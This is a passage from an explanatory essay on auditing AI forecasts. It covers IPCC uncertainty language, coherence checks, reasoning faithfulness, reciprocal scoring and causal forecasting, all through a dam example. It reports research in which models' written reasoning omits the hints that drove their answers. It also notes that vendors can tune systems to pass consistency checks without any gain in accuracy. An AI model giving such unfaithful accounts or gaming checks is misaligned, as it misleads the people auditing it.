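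As before, each forecaster has a 20% chance of forecasting 4% when the true probability is 1%. In the middle row of the table, half of that 20% comes from a common cause, such as an exaggerated news story that misleads all three.

| Source of the forecasters' mistakes | Evidence for 4% over 1% | Town's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64 to 1 | 3.6% |
| Half from a common cause | 5 to 1 | 2.0% |
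| One system sold three times | 4 to 1 | 1.9% |

The town should drain the reservoir if the forecasts' mistakes are independent and leave it full if all three forecasts come from one system. If the same news story could mislead all three, the town's estimate is almost exactly at the threshold for draining. Buying more forecasts would not help much, because the story would still have a 10% chance of misleading all of them. However many companies took part, the evidence from agreement could never exceed ten to one, and the town's estimate could never exceed 2.5%.

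The town can look for the common cause by asking each company which language model it uses, which pages its system read, and whether the system saw a published estimate of the dam's risk. If all three forecasts cite the same news story, the companies can run their systems again without it. If the forecasts then fall to 1%, the town will know that it had one piece of evidence instead of three, and it can send someone to check whether the story is true.

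## How the IPCC separates confidence from probability

The IPCC reports likelihood, the probability of an outcome, separately from confidence, a judgment of how well founded a finding is. For example, if a town learns that three forecasts of 4% all came from one news story, the number is still 4%, but the town has less reason to rely on it. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules in four pages.

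### From evidence to likelihood

IPCC authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type (such as theory, measurements or models), amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research point the same way. Authors then rate agreement across the scientific community, not just among a chapter's authors, as low, medium or high. Agreement can be low even when the evidence is consistent, because ten poor studies can reach the same result without persuading many scientists.

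Next, authors combine the two ratings into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams could choose different levels from the same ratings. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those ratings without a confidence level.

IPCC authors add a likelihood only if they can quantify the uncertainty, using statistics, model results or expert judgment. Normally they must also have high or very high confidence in the finding, and then they need not state the confidence level. "Likely" on its own therefore means "likely, with at least high confidence". If authors give a likelihood despite lower confidence, they state the confidence level beside it.

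| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability ranges for the IPCC's terms overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". IPCC authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full probability distribution when authors know enough to give one. The town would need numbers too, because 1% and 4% both count as "very unlikely" and the threshold for draining the reservoir lies between them.

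When one finding depends on another, IPCC authors rate the two separately. For example, an engineer could have very high confidence that a flood of a given size would overflow a dam, but low confidence in any estimate of how often such floods occur.

### Authors, reviewers and the paper trail

For each main finding, authors also write a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind the finding. The chapter's summary refers to that passage, so a reader who doubts a sentence in the summary can trace it back to the studies.

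The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a committee wrote for a workshop and the panel has not endorsed, describes how the IPCC produces a report over three to four years. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected scientists who lead each working group select 10 to 20 for each chapter. Outside experts review the first full draft, and experts and governments review the second. Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Authors must answer every outside comment, either accepting it or explaining why they did not, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers. Two or three review editors per chapter check that the authors have considered the comments. In the last assessment, the working group on cutting emissions received 22,000 comments in the expert review and 32,000 in the joint review with governments.

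The seventh assessment is at an early stage of this process. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the expert review of the first draft on physical science for 10 August to 2 October. Davies (2026), in *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3*, reports that one chapter drew more than 4,000 comments and that the authors met in Tanzania in November, after the review. Governments have agreed a budget for 2027 but not a publication timeline, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

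The IPCC does not appear to have replaced the 2010 rules for this assessment. The workshop paper still cites them as the basis for confidence statements, and uncertainty language is not among the twelve cross-cutting topics that the IPCC (2025) listed after experts met to plan the assessment. However, in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, propose an update for research on the effects of climate policies. They argue that confidence statements often rest on expert judgment instead of a process that others could repeat, and they would base the statements on systematic reviews, which follow a set procedure for finding and grading studies.

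### Two forecasts of 4%

With good support, the dam forecast might read like this in the IPCC's form:

> The dam has a 4% chance of failing within ten years, with a plausible range of 3–5% (high confidence). The evidence is robust, consisting of twenty years of seepage measurements, a recent inspection, a calculation of the spillway's capacity, and failure rates for several hundred similar dams. Agreement is high because the operator's engineers and the regulator's engineers worked separately and reached similar figures.

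With poor support, it might read like this:

> The dam may be more likely to fail than similar dams (limited evidence, low agreement). The evidence is the national failure rate and one news story about seepage. An AI forecaster gives a 4% chance of failure within ten years, but an engineer who knows the dam considers it sound. Neither has seen the operator's measurements.

The second version gives no headline probability because the support for one is too weak, and it includes the 4% only as one piece of evidence. A vendor who reported "4%" in both cases would hide this difference in support from the town.

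The difference affects how far new evidence should move the estimate. Suppose the true chance is equally likely to be 3% or 5% in the well-supported case, and 0.5% or 7.5% in the other. Both average 4%. An inspector then finds no seepage, a result four times as probable if the lower figure is right. The well-supported estimate falls to 3.4%, and the town should still drain the reservoir. The poorly supported estimate falls to 1.9%, just below the threshold, so the town should leave it full.

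### How authors and readers interpret the terms

IPCC authors often depart from the scale. In a 2018 survey, reported in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked authors what range of probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely". The table shows how many answers fell within the official range.

| Term | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
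|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

Part of the drop under medium confidence comes from the scoring, because authors gave wider ranges when confidence was medium, and a wide range is less likely to fit inside the official one. But both ends of their ranges also moved towards 50%, which suggests that many authors treated weak support as a reason to change the probability itself. This would raise the estimates for rare disasters. A reader who took "very unlikely (medium confidence)" to mean 15% would drain a reservoir even if the authors had meant 1%.

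Use of the rules also varied by field. Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 50% of engineers, although only 16 physical scientists answered. The scale is also easy to misremember. In one place in their paper, Kause and colleagues give "exceptionally unlikely" as 0–10% instead of the official 0–1%.

In earlier experiments that Kause and colleagues review, people tended to interpret likelihood terms to fit their existing beliefs, and their probability estimates shifted towards the middle of the scale. Printing the numerical range beside the term can reduce both problems. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that readers may adjust their interpretation to the size of the possible consequences, so they could take "very unlikely" to mean one probability for a dam failure and another for afternoon rain.

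Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes complaints that IPCC authors applied the confidence and likelihood scales inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the distinctions between them remain unclear. Some authors Janzwood interviewed treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a judgment about the quality of a likelihood estimate. One author in Kause and colleagues' survey refused to combine evidence and agreement into a single confidence level.

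The 2010 rules were meant to fix such inconsistency. In the fourth assessment, the IPCC's three working groups had followed different conventions. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes the InterAcademy Council's 2010 review of the panel. The council recommended that all three groups rate evidence and agreement, as the group on cutting emissions already did. Mastrandrea and colleagues made those ratings the starting point for all three groups.

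The remaining confusion is a reason to change how authors present their judgments, but not to merge the confidence and probability scales. If a report gives the probability as a number and rates evidence and agreement separately, a reader can disagree with the authors' confidence level and still use the rest.

### Unlikely but severe outcomes

A process that favours well-established findings can leave out serious dangers. The IPCC noted that its fourth assessment did not include rapid changes in the flow of polar ice. Yet a planner building a levee needs to know how high the sea could rise if the ice moves fast, as well as the middle of the projected range.

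Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged authors to report the extremes of the range, with numbers where possible. They pointed out that unlikely outcomes can matter a great deal when the damage is large, lasting or irreversible. They also said authors should report findings with low or very low confidence only for matters of major concern, which allows authors to report a poorly understood danger without overstating what they know. At the planning meeting for the seventh assessment, experts added tipping points and other large one-off events to the list of topics.

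Government approval can make the wording even more cautious. When governments met to approve the 2021 summary on physical science, Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly questioned wording outside the official scales and objected to "unequivocally" in a statement about human influence on the climate. The authors defended the statement as fact, and the delegates accepted a version that specified warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land. German delegates pressed for stronger wording, asking why the authors had called one finding "virtually certain" instead of stating it as fact.

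Some authors avoid such disputes by leaving contentious findings out of the summary, according to Janzwood's interviews. If an IPCC summary does not mention a danger, that is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small. The longer report receives less political scrutiny and can include findings that the summary omits. One author Janzwood interviewed also valued having to justify a confidence level, calling it a "reality check".

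Discussion can also lead a group to dismiss a warning. Mastrandrea and colleagues caution that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that members write down their own judgments before any discussion. Suppose five engineers privately put the dam's chance of failure at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 12%. In discussion, they might settle on about 1%, although their estimates average 3.3%. If all five estimates were recorded, the town would know to ask the fifth engineer about the 12%.

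### How confidence should affect the decision

Mastrandrea and colleagues do not explain how a decision-maker should use confidence, and it seems irrelevant to a decision based on expected loss. If the town must act today and its best estimate is 4%, draining the reservoir has the lower expected loss whether or not the estimate is well founded.

This argument depends on the 4% already taking account of everything the town knows, including how weak the evidence is. An AI forecaster's number may not do that. If it doesn't, the town should use confidence to decide how far to move from its previous estimate towards the forecast. A town that had put the risk at 1.3%, based on the safety ratings of similar dams, should move most of the way to a well-supported 4% and only a little towards a poorly supported one.

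Confidence also helps the town decide whether to pay for more evidence, such as an inspection that would reveal the true chance of failure. In the well-supported case, the inspection would show 3% or 5%. The town would drain the reservoir either way, so the inspection would be worth nothing for this decision. In the poorly supported case, the inspection would show 0.5% half the time. The town would then leave the reservoir full, at an expected loss of 0.25 units instead of the 1 unit that draining costs. Saving 0.75 units half the time makes the inspection worth 0.375 units on average, if the risk while the inspector works is negligible. Some decision rules give confidence a larger role, for instance by requiring more of it when the stakes are higher.

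### A faster version for AI forecasts

The IPCC's sixth assessment drew on about 60,000 references, whereas an AI forecast takes minutes and there may be no published research on the dam. In that case, the evidence would have to include inspection reports, measurements and the records of similar dams. The agreement rating needs even more care, because ten runs of one model share most of their errors and are more like ten members of an author team than a scientific community.

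The IPCC workshop paper states that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings, because they require human judgment about the quality of evidence and knowledge that experts may not yet have published. If so, an AI forecaster could not rate its own confidence. The paper cites research showing that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident, and it attributes AI's limitations to the way the systems are built. But overconfidence in current models does not rule out an AI system that could assign these ratings, especially given AI forecasters' record with probabilities.

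A vendor could test confidence ratings on questions that will be resolved within months, by attaching a rating to every forecast in advance and comparing the groups once the outcomes are known. The ratings would be informative if, for example, events given a 20% probability happened 20% of the time when confidence was high and 35% of the time when it was low. Even a good result would be weak evidence about ten-year forecasts for dams, so people who know dams should check the ratings. The IPCC has stricter rules for its forthcoming report on cities. Authors may use AI for tasks such as searching and translation if they disclose it, but may not use it to draw scientific conclusions.

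A faster version of the IPCC process could drop the worldwide meetings and government approval, but the evidence should still be rated before anyone settles on a probability. GRADE, a framework medical researchers use to judge how certain a body of evidence is, provides a checklist of five problems: bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and selective publication. For the town's dam, failure rates from another type of dam would be indirect evidence, and news coverage would be selective. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the vendor should be free to report that instead of a percentage.

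The vendor should also supply a traceable account that links each important claim to a saved copy of its source and explains how the claim affected the forecast. A list of the 212 sources behind the common-cold forecast would not be enough, because it would not show which sources mattered. The vendor should record the model version and the date too, because the same question may later get a different answer.

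Outside review can follow the IPCC's rules on a much smaller scale. Two engineers could send written objections, the vendor would have to answer each one, and a third person would check the answers. That might take days instead of years. The engineers should write down their own estimates before they see the AI's 4%, because people tend to stay too close to a number they have already seen.

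## Checking a forecast before its outcome is known

An auditor can run some tests on a forecast the day it arrives, because they don't depend on the outcome. The auditor can check whether the system's probabilities are consistent with one another and whether the factual claims in its argument are true. The auditor can also change the evidence and see whether the probability changes.

### Probabilities that have to fit together

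If an AI forecaster gives the dam a 4% chance of failing within ten years and, in a separate session, a 90% chance of surviving that period, at least one of the numbers is wrong. A forecaster is coherent if its probabilities agree with one another under the rules of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tests coherence by generating sets of logically related questions, putting each question to the system separately, and comparing the answers against ten rules. The table gives six of the rules, each with answers about dams that would break it.

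| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 4% that the dam fails, 90% that it survives |
| Rewording | The same question gets the same answer | 4% for "within ten years", 7% for "in the next decade" |
| Consequence | An event cannot be likelier than something it implies | 5% for failure within five years, 4% within ten |
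| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 4% for this dam, 3% for another, 9% for at least one of them |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 10% for a record storm, 31% for failure if it comes, 1% for both |
| Expected evidence | The overall chance is the weighted average of the chances with and without some other event | 31% with the storm, 1% without it, 10% for the storm, 2% overall |

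### The profit a bettor could guarantee

To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues measure how much money a bettor could make from them. They treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A bettor could buy a "fails" ticket for 4 cents and a "survives" ticket for 90 cents, then collect $1 whether or not the dam failed, for a profit of 6 cents.

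In their version, prices move as the bettor trades. Moving an event's price from *f* to *p* earns ln(*p*/*f*) if the event happens and ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)] if it does not. Let *a* be the stated chance of failure and *b* the stated chance of survival. The bettor moves these to *p* and 1 − *p*, which do add up to 100%, and earns

- ln[*p*²/(*a*(1 − *b*))] if the dam fails
- ln[(1 − *p*)²/((1 − *a*)*b*)] if it survives

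The guaranteed profit is largest when *p* makes the two amounts equal, and it is then

−2 ln[√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)]

With *a* = 0.04 and *b* = 0.90, the square roots are 0.063 and 0.930, and the profit is about 0.015. The dam forecasts therefore fail the check, because Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. That threshold is roughly the profit from giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Forecasts of 50% and 56% miss a total of 100% by six points, as the dam forecasts do, but they would pass with a profit of 0.004 because the measure is stricter near 0% and 100%.

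The check is still not strict enough for the town. If the system had given a 4% chance of failure and a 98.5% chance of survival, the profit would be only 0.006, and the answers would pass. But the second answer implies a 1.5% chance of failure, at which the town would leave the reservoir full, while at 4% it would drain it. The original pair fails the check, but it implies a 4% or 10% chance of failure, and the town would drain the reservoir at either. An auditor should therefore look at both the profit and whether the chance of failure implied by each answer is above or below 2%.

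### Do coherent forecasters predict better?

Paleka and colleagues compared the coherence of forecasts from eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with their Brier scores. They tested most of the models both with and without written reasoning. They used 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All the questions settled in the summer of 2024. Less coherent systems tended to be less accurate. Across all ten checks, the correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions.

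Failures on the conditional check correlated most strongly with Brier scores, at 0.92 and 0.71. Negation, the easiest check to run, correlated at 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where systems that failed it more were if anything slightly more accurate. Some of the overall relationship probably exists because stronger models do better at most things. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

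Later studies found a closer relationship between coherence and accuracy in newer models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events involving a stock's next-day return. A computer then searched for the combination of bets with the highest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. The profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. The dam's 4% and 90% would score 0.03. The models' coherence ranking nearly matched their ranking by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have learned the stock returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, reports a rank correlation of 0.85 among nine of its own agents.

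These correlations compare whole systems, so they could help the town choose between two vendors, but they do not show that a coherent system's 4% for this dam is right. No one has shown that they hold for ten-year forecasts either. Andrews and Sarkar ran their test on stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, so an auditor can measure coherence at that range, but the outcomes are unknown. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that settle by 2028, so a comparison over several years will be possible then.

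The way the auditor asks the questions strongly affects how coherent the forecasts appear. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. A vendor's demonstration that presents related questions together will therefore look better than a client's everyday use, so the auditor should ask each question in a fresh session. The auditor can also test whether an irrelevant remark changes the forecasts. Telling the same model that the user's phone battery was at 70% made its forecasts less coherent, and some remarks of this kind increased incoherence about tenfold.

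### Repairing an incoherent forecast

Forecasts are easy to make coherent after the fact. In the dam example, the vendor could publish the bettor's own prices, 6.4% for failure and 93.6% for survival. Paleka and colleagues tried this kind of correction on GPT-4o-mini's forecasts. The corrected forecasts were more coherent on the check used for the correction, but they were not reliably more coherent on other checks or more accurate.

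*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a limit of consistency checks with an election. Suppose a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These cannot both be right, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one, but the rules of probability do not show which is wrong. Setting both to 45% helps if the true chances are 50% and 40%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was correct and the change makes it wrong.

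Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read the arguments behind a group of related forecasts and revise the forecasts together. They tested it on GPT-5.1's answers to 1,587 ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts | 2.8% better |
| Asking a language model to reconcile them, without training | 4.0% worse |
| Averaging ten runs of the original system | 6.6% better |
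| Trained model without the arguments | 2.7% better |
| Trained model with the arguments | 9.3% better |

The training also rewarded accuracy directly, so coherence alone cannot explain the full 9.3%. But the drop to 2.7% without the arguments suggests that a contradiction is most useful as a reason to examine the evidence.

Passing every check is weak evidence that a forecast is right. A system that gave every dam a 0.1% chance of failing, and derived all its other answers from that figure, would be coherent even if 4% of the dams failed. A system that answered 50% to every question would pass the negation, rewording and expected-evidence checks. A vendor can also train a system to pass the checks, or calculate the chance of survival by subtracting the chance of failure from 100%, so that the system passes the negation check however inaccurate its forecast is.

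### Cited facts and stated reasons

The auditor should next open the sources and check that they support the argument. If the argument has 212 sources, the auditor could check a random sample, but finding no faults in 30 citations would show only that probably fewer than about 10% of all the citations are faulty. Starting with the facts that the argument depends on most is more efficient, provided the system also relied on them to make its forecast.

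A model's written reasoning often leaves out what led to its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) shows that leading models sometimes justify an answer after the fact, without mentioning the bias that produced it, even when the question contains no trick. Models trained to reason at length still did this, but less often. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers hinted at a wrong answer or reordered the options. The answers changed, but the written reasoning did not mention the hint or the order. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), models also differ widely in how often they leave out key factors, so an auditor cannot assume that a result for one vendor's model applies to another's.

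Researchers test whether a model relied on its stated reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, or replacing it with meaningless text, then checking whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be self-consistent, uses a test that suits forecasts better. The researcher changes the factor that the model identified as decisive and checks whether the new answer is the one its reasoning implied.

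For the dam, the auditor would run the system on a fixed set of documents, then run it again without the inspection report it called decisive. The documents must be fixed because a system with web access could find the same facts elsewhere. The auditor would also need to repeat both runs, because forecasts can vary by chance. If single runs typically vary by two percentage points, the averages of ten runs with the report and ten without it would have to differ by about 1.8 points before the auditor could rule out chance. A fall from 4% to 1.5% would be large enough, but a fall from 4% to 3% would not.

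Removing a report of seepage at a dam may leave the forecast unchanged even if the system used the report, because another document may contain the same finding. The auditor can check by editing every mention of seepage so that the documents describe a dry dam. If the forecast still stays at 4%, it does not depend on seepage, even if the system's argument cites it.

With many forecasts, the auditor can also test whether the system gives new evidence a fair hearing. A rational forecaster cannot predict which way its own estimate will move, since it would already have moved. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured how well a model's first estimate predicted its later change of mind:

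change in estimate = *c* + *M* × first estimate

*M* should be about zero. If it is positive, high estimates tend to rise further relative to low ones, as if the model's reasoning were reinforcing its first estimate. He and colleagues found a positive *M* in most of the settings they tested, including forecasting. A positive *M* could also mean that the first estimates were too cautious, but a higher *M* was associated with worse Brier scores.

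### Splitting the forecast into parts

A person who cannot judge a forecast that a dam has a 4% chance of failing within ten years may be able to judge part of it. An auditor can ask the AI system separately for the chance of a record storm in that period and for the chance of failure with and without one. If the answers are 10%, 11% and 1%, they imply an overall chance of failure of 2%, half the system's direct forecast. A hydrologist can then examine the 10% chance of a storm, and a dam engineer can examine the 11% chance of failure if one occurs.

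Small errors compound when a forecast multiplies several estimates. If the true chance of failure is 4% and the system multiplies four estimates that are each 20% too low, its result is 0.8⁴ × 4%, or about 1.6%. The town would then leave the reservoir full because of four errors that might each look harmless. If the system instead adds up the ways the dam could fail and omits one, such as an earthquake, its total will be too low.

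### Early indicators

An early outcome can be evidence about a later one. Suppose the town thinks the chance of failure is equally likely to be 4% or 1%, which averages to 2.5%. Engineers put the chance that seepage will rise next year at 70% if the higher figure is right and 20% if the lower one is. If seepage rises, the town's estimate increases to 3.3%. If it does not, the estimate falls to 1.8% and the town should leave the reservoir full. Checking seepage helps only if the town can wait a year to decide.

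Good indicators are hard to find for disputed long-range risks. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

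Accuracy on questions that settle early might instead show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The institute tried this with 169 experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. After 38 short-range questions had settled, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported almost no correlation between accuracy on them and forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. Short-range accuracy therefore could not settle the disagreement about long-range risk, though the more accurate forecasters may still turn out to be better at long range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but treats moving from those to long-range questions as an open problem.

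### Scoring forecasters against one another

Without an outcome, a tournament has no obvious way to reward accuracy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two teams and paying each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other team to research the question carefully, their best guess at that team's answer is their own best estimate. However, everyone would also be paid if they all answered zero without doing any research, so the method depends on each forecaster believing that at least some of the others will research the question.

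In the main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as the oil price and COVID-19 cases in India, about four weeks ahead. Karger and colleagues randomly offered them prizes for accuracy, prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or prizes by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for people predicting the outcome, −0.52 for those predicting the panel and −0.34 for the lottery group. Predicting the panel therefore worked about as well as predicting the outcome, and both did better than prizes by lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, people predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting the outcome (−0.51 against −0.61).

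This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try harder. It is weaker evidence for the full method because, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, the participants were matching a separate panel of superforecasters, not one another. The questions were also about the next month, and anyone could look up the recent figures.

The second study was closer to the intended use and shows the danger of shared error. In August 2020, two teams of skilled forecasters, who did not talk to each other, estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83), but their combined median forecast for deaths without a new policy was too low, at 280,000 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The US recorded almost 379,000 deaths in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months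 of 2021. Forecasters who had expected that many deaths would have lost money by reporting their true estimates.

Private information causes the same problem. Karger and colleagues answer that if each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. For the seepage measurements in the dam operator's files, a 1% chance per member might be more realistic, and the whole team would then miss them about 60% of the time. A forecaster on the other team who had seen the measurements would then earn more by ignoring them.

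*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposed asking people to predict one another's forecasts on the longest-range questions, and the 2022 tournament did so. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. This may be because people who understand the arguments worry less, or because people with typical opinions find it easier to guess what others think. *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey, found that skill at predicting peers was largely unrelated to people's own forecasts.

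Reciprocal scoring would be least informative between AI forecasters built on the same language model. They share so many errors that each could predict the other's estimate by answering the question itself. The town would learn more by having the AI forecaster and a panel of dam engineers predict each other's estimates, then asking about any dam where either side's prediction was far off.

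## When acting on a forecast removes the evidence about it

An auditor who checks a forecast early usually expects to learn later whether it was right. If the town drains the reservoir, the auditor will never find out. The dam won't fail in the next ten years because there will be no water behind it, and nobody will know whether it would have failed if full. Supporters and opponents of the draining will be able to disagree about whether it saved the town or wasted the water, with no evidence from the outcome to settle the question.

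Acting on warnings also distorts a forecaster's track record. Suppose Ben correctly gives 100 dams a 31% chance of failure and another 900 a 1% chance. If owners drain every reservoir with a forecast above 2%, only the 900 are left to score. Nine of them fail, so Ben looks perfectly calibrated. In another country, all 1,000 dams have a 1% chance of failing, but Dora wrongly gives 100 of them a 31% chance. The owners drain those reservoirs, nine of the other 900 dams fail, and Dora's record is identical to Ben's. Both countries spend 100 units on draining, but Ben's avoids 31 failures that would have cost 1,550 units, while Dora's avoids about one, which would have cost 50.

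Missed disasters therefore show up in the record but false alarms do not, so a forecaster can exaggerate dangers without harming their scores.

Once the reservoir is empty, engineers can gather some evidence by inspecting the face of the dam that was under water. If they find a cavity, the warning about seepage had a real cause, but they still cannot tell whether dams with such cavities fail 4% of the time or 1%.

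### Conditional, causal and self-affecting forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. A causal forecast gives the chance of an event if someone takes an action, regardless of what would normally lead them to take it. A self-affecting forecast changes the chance of the event it is about, because people react to the forecast.

The town needs a causal forecast for each of its options, because draining is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 2 percentage points. A conditional forecast can give a very different answer. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage, with and without a US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI before the end of 2026. It answered 62% with the law and 8% without it. A legislator could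 easily conclude from these figures that a pause makes a disaster about eight times more likely.

The model's reasoning supported the opposite conclusion. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing and predicted that Congress would pass it only after some shock, which would also make a disaster more likely. The invented figures below show how the model's two answers could be consistent with a pause reducing the danger.

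| Situation | Futures out of 10,000 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Shock, then a pause | 140 | 66% |
| Shock, no pause | 60 | 80% |
| No shock, but a pause | 10 | 4% |
| No shock, no pause | 9,790 | 7.5% |

The pause lowers the risk of disaster whether or not there is a shock. But 140 of the 150 futures with a pause also have a shock, so disaster happens in 62% of those 150, compared with 8% of the futures without a pause. Applying each policy to all 10,000 futures, 2% of which have a shock, isolates the effect of the pause itself. The chance of disaster is then about 5% with a pause and 9% without one.

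Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could make this kind of correction on a large scale. Ten yes-or-no background conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel to forecast but feasible for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method also requires the list to include every important common cause. If the table had left out the shock, accurate forecasts for every remaining row would not have revealed the omission.

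FutureSearch tells its system to imagine advising the decision-maker in person, and to forecast the outcome under each option while letting everyone else react. The company says this works when one person is deciding, supplies the relevant background, will decide soon, and cannot easily reverse the decision. Draining the reservoir meets the last two conditions, although a divided town council may not meet the first. Irreversibility makes the question clearer because the system does not have to predict whether the town will reverse the decision next year. But FutureSearch's evidence is that the system's reasoning resembles a good human adviser's. The company gives no scores for causal forecasts, and it says the approach did not fix the AI pause example.

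### How well AI systems predict the effects of actions

Good results on ordinary questions do not guarantee good conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the task. Alexander gives no figures, and the institute does not appear to have published the test. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on such questions. They were working on a benchmark that should give a better measure within months.

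The institute has published a method for testing causal forecasts that uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) give a model a report on a game at turn 60 and ask about later turns. To test a causal forecast, they copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy run. They can then see what happens with and without the change, which is impossible with a real dam.

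In their pilots, Lee and colleagues changed a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models forecast more accurately on average when told about the change, improving by 0.029 to 0.057 for the government and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, adding a condition with no content left its Brier score almost unchanged (0.165, compared with 0.169), while the real change of government raised it to 0.360. The researchers take this as a sign that the model reacted to the change rather than the word "if". However, always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.25, so the reaction was not necessarily a good one. They describe the pilots as a demonstration, not a full test.

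A larger test on the same game came out in October. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran 475 game worlds and asked eleven models how changes to such things as treasuries, cities and attitudes would affect later events. They scored the predicted effects as

1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the true effects)

If a change adds ten cities, a model that predicts ten scores 1, and a model that predicts zero or twenty scores 0.

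Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but on the main set of worlds all eleven scored below zero for size, meaning they would have done better by predicting no change. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and nine of the eleven scored below −0.3. The models mainly overreacted, changing their forecasts about as much after irrelevant or negligible edits as after real ones. Even when they got the direction right, between 17% and 35% of their predicted effects were more than twice the true size.

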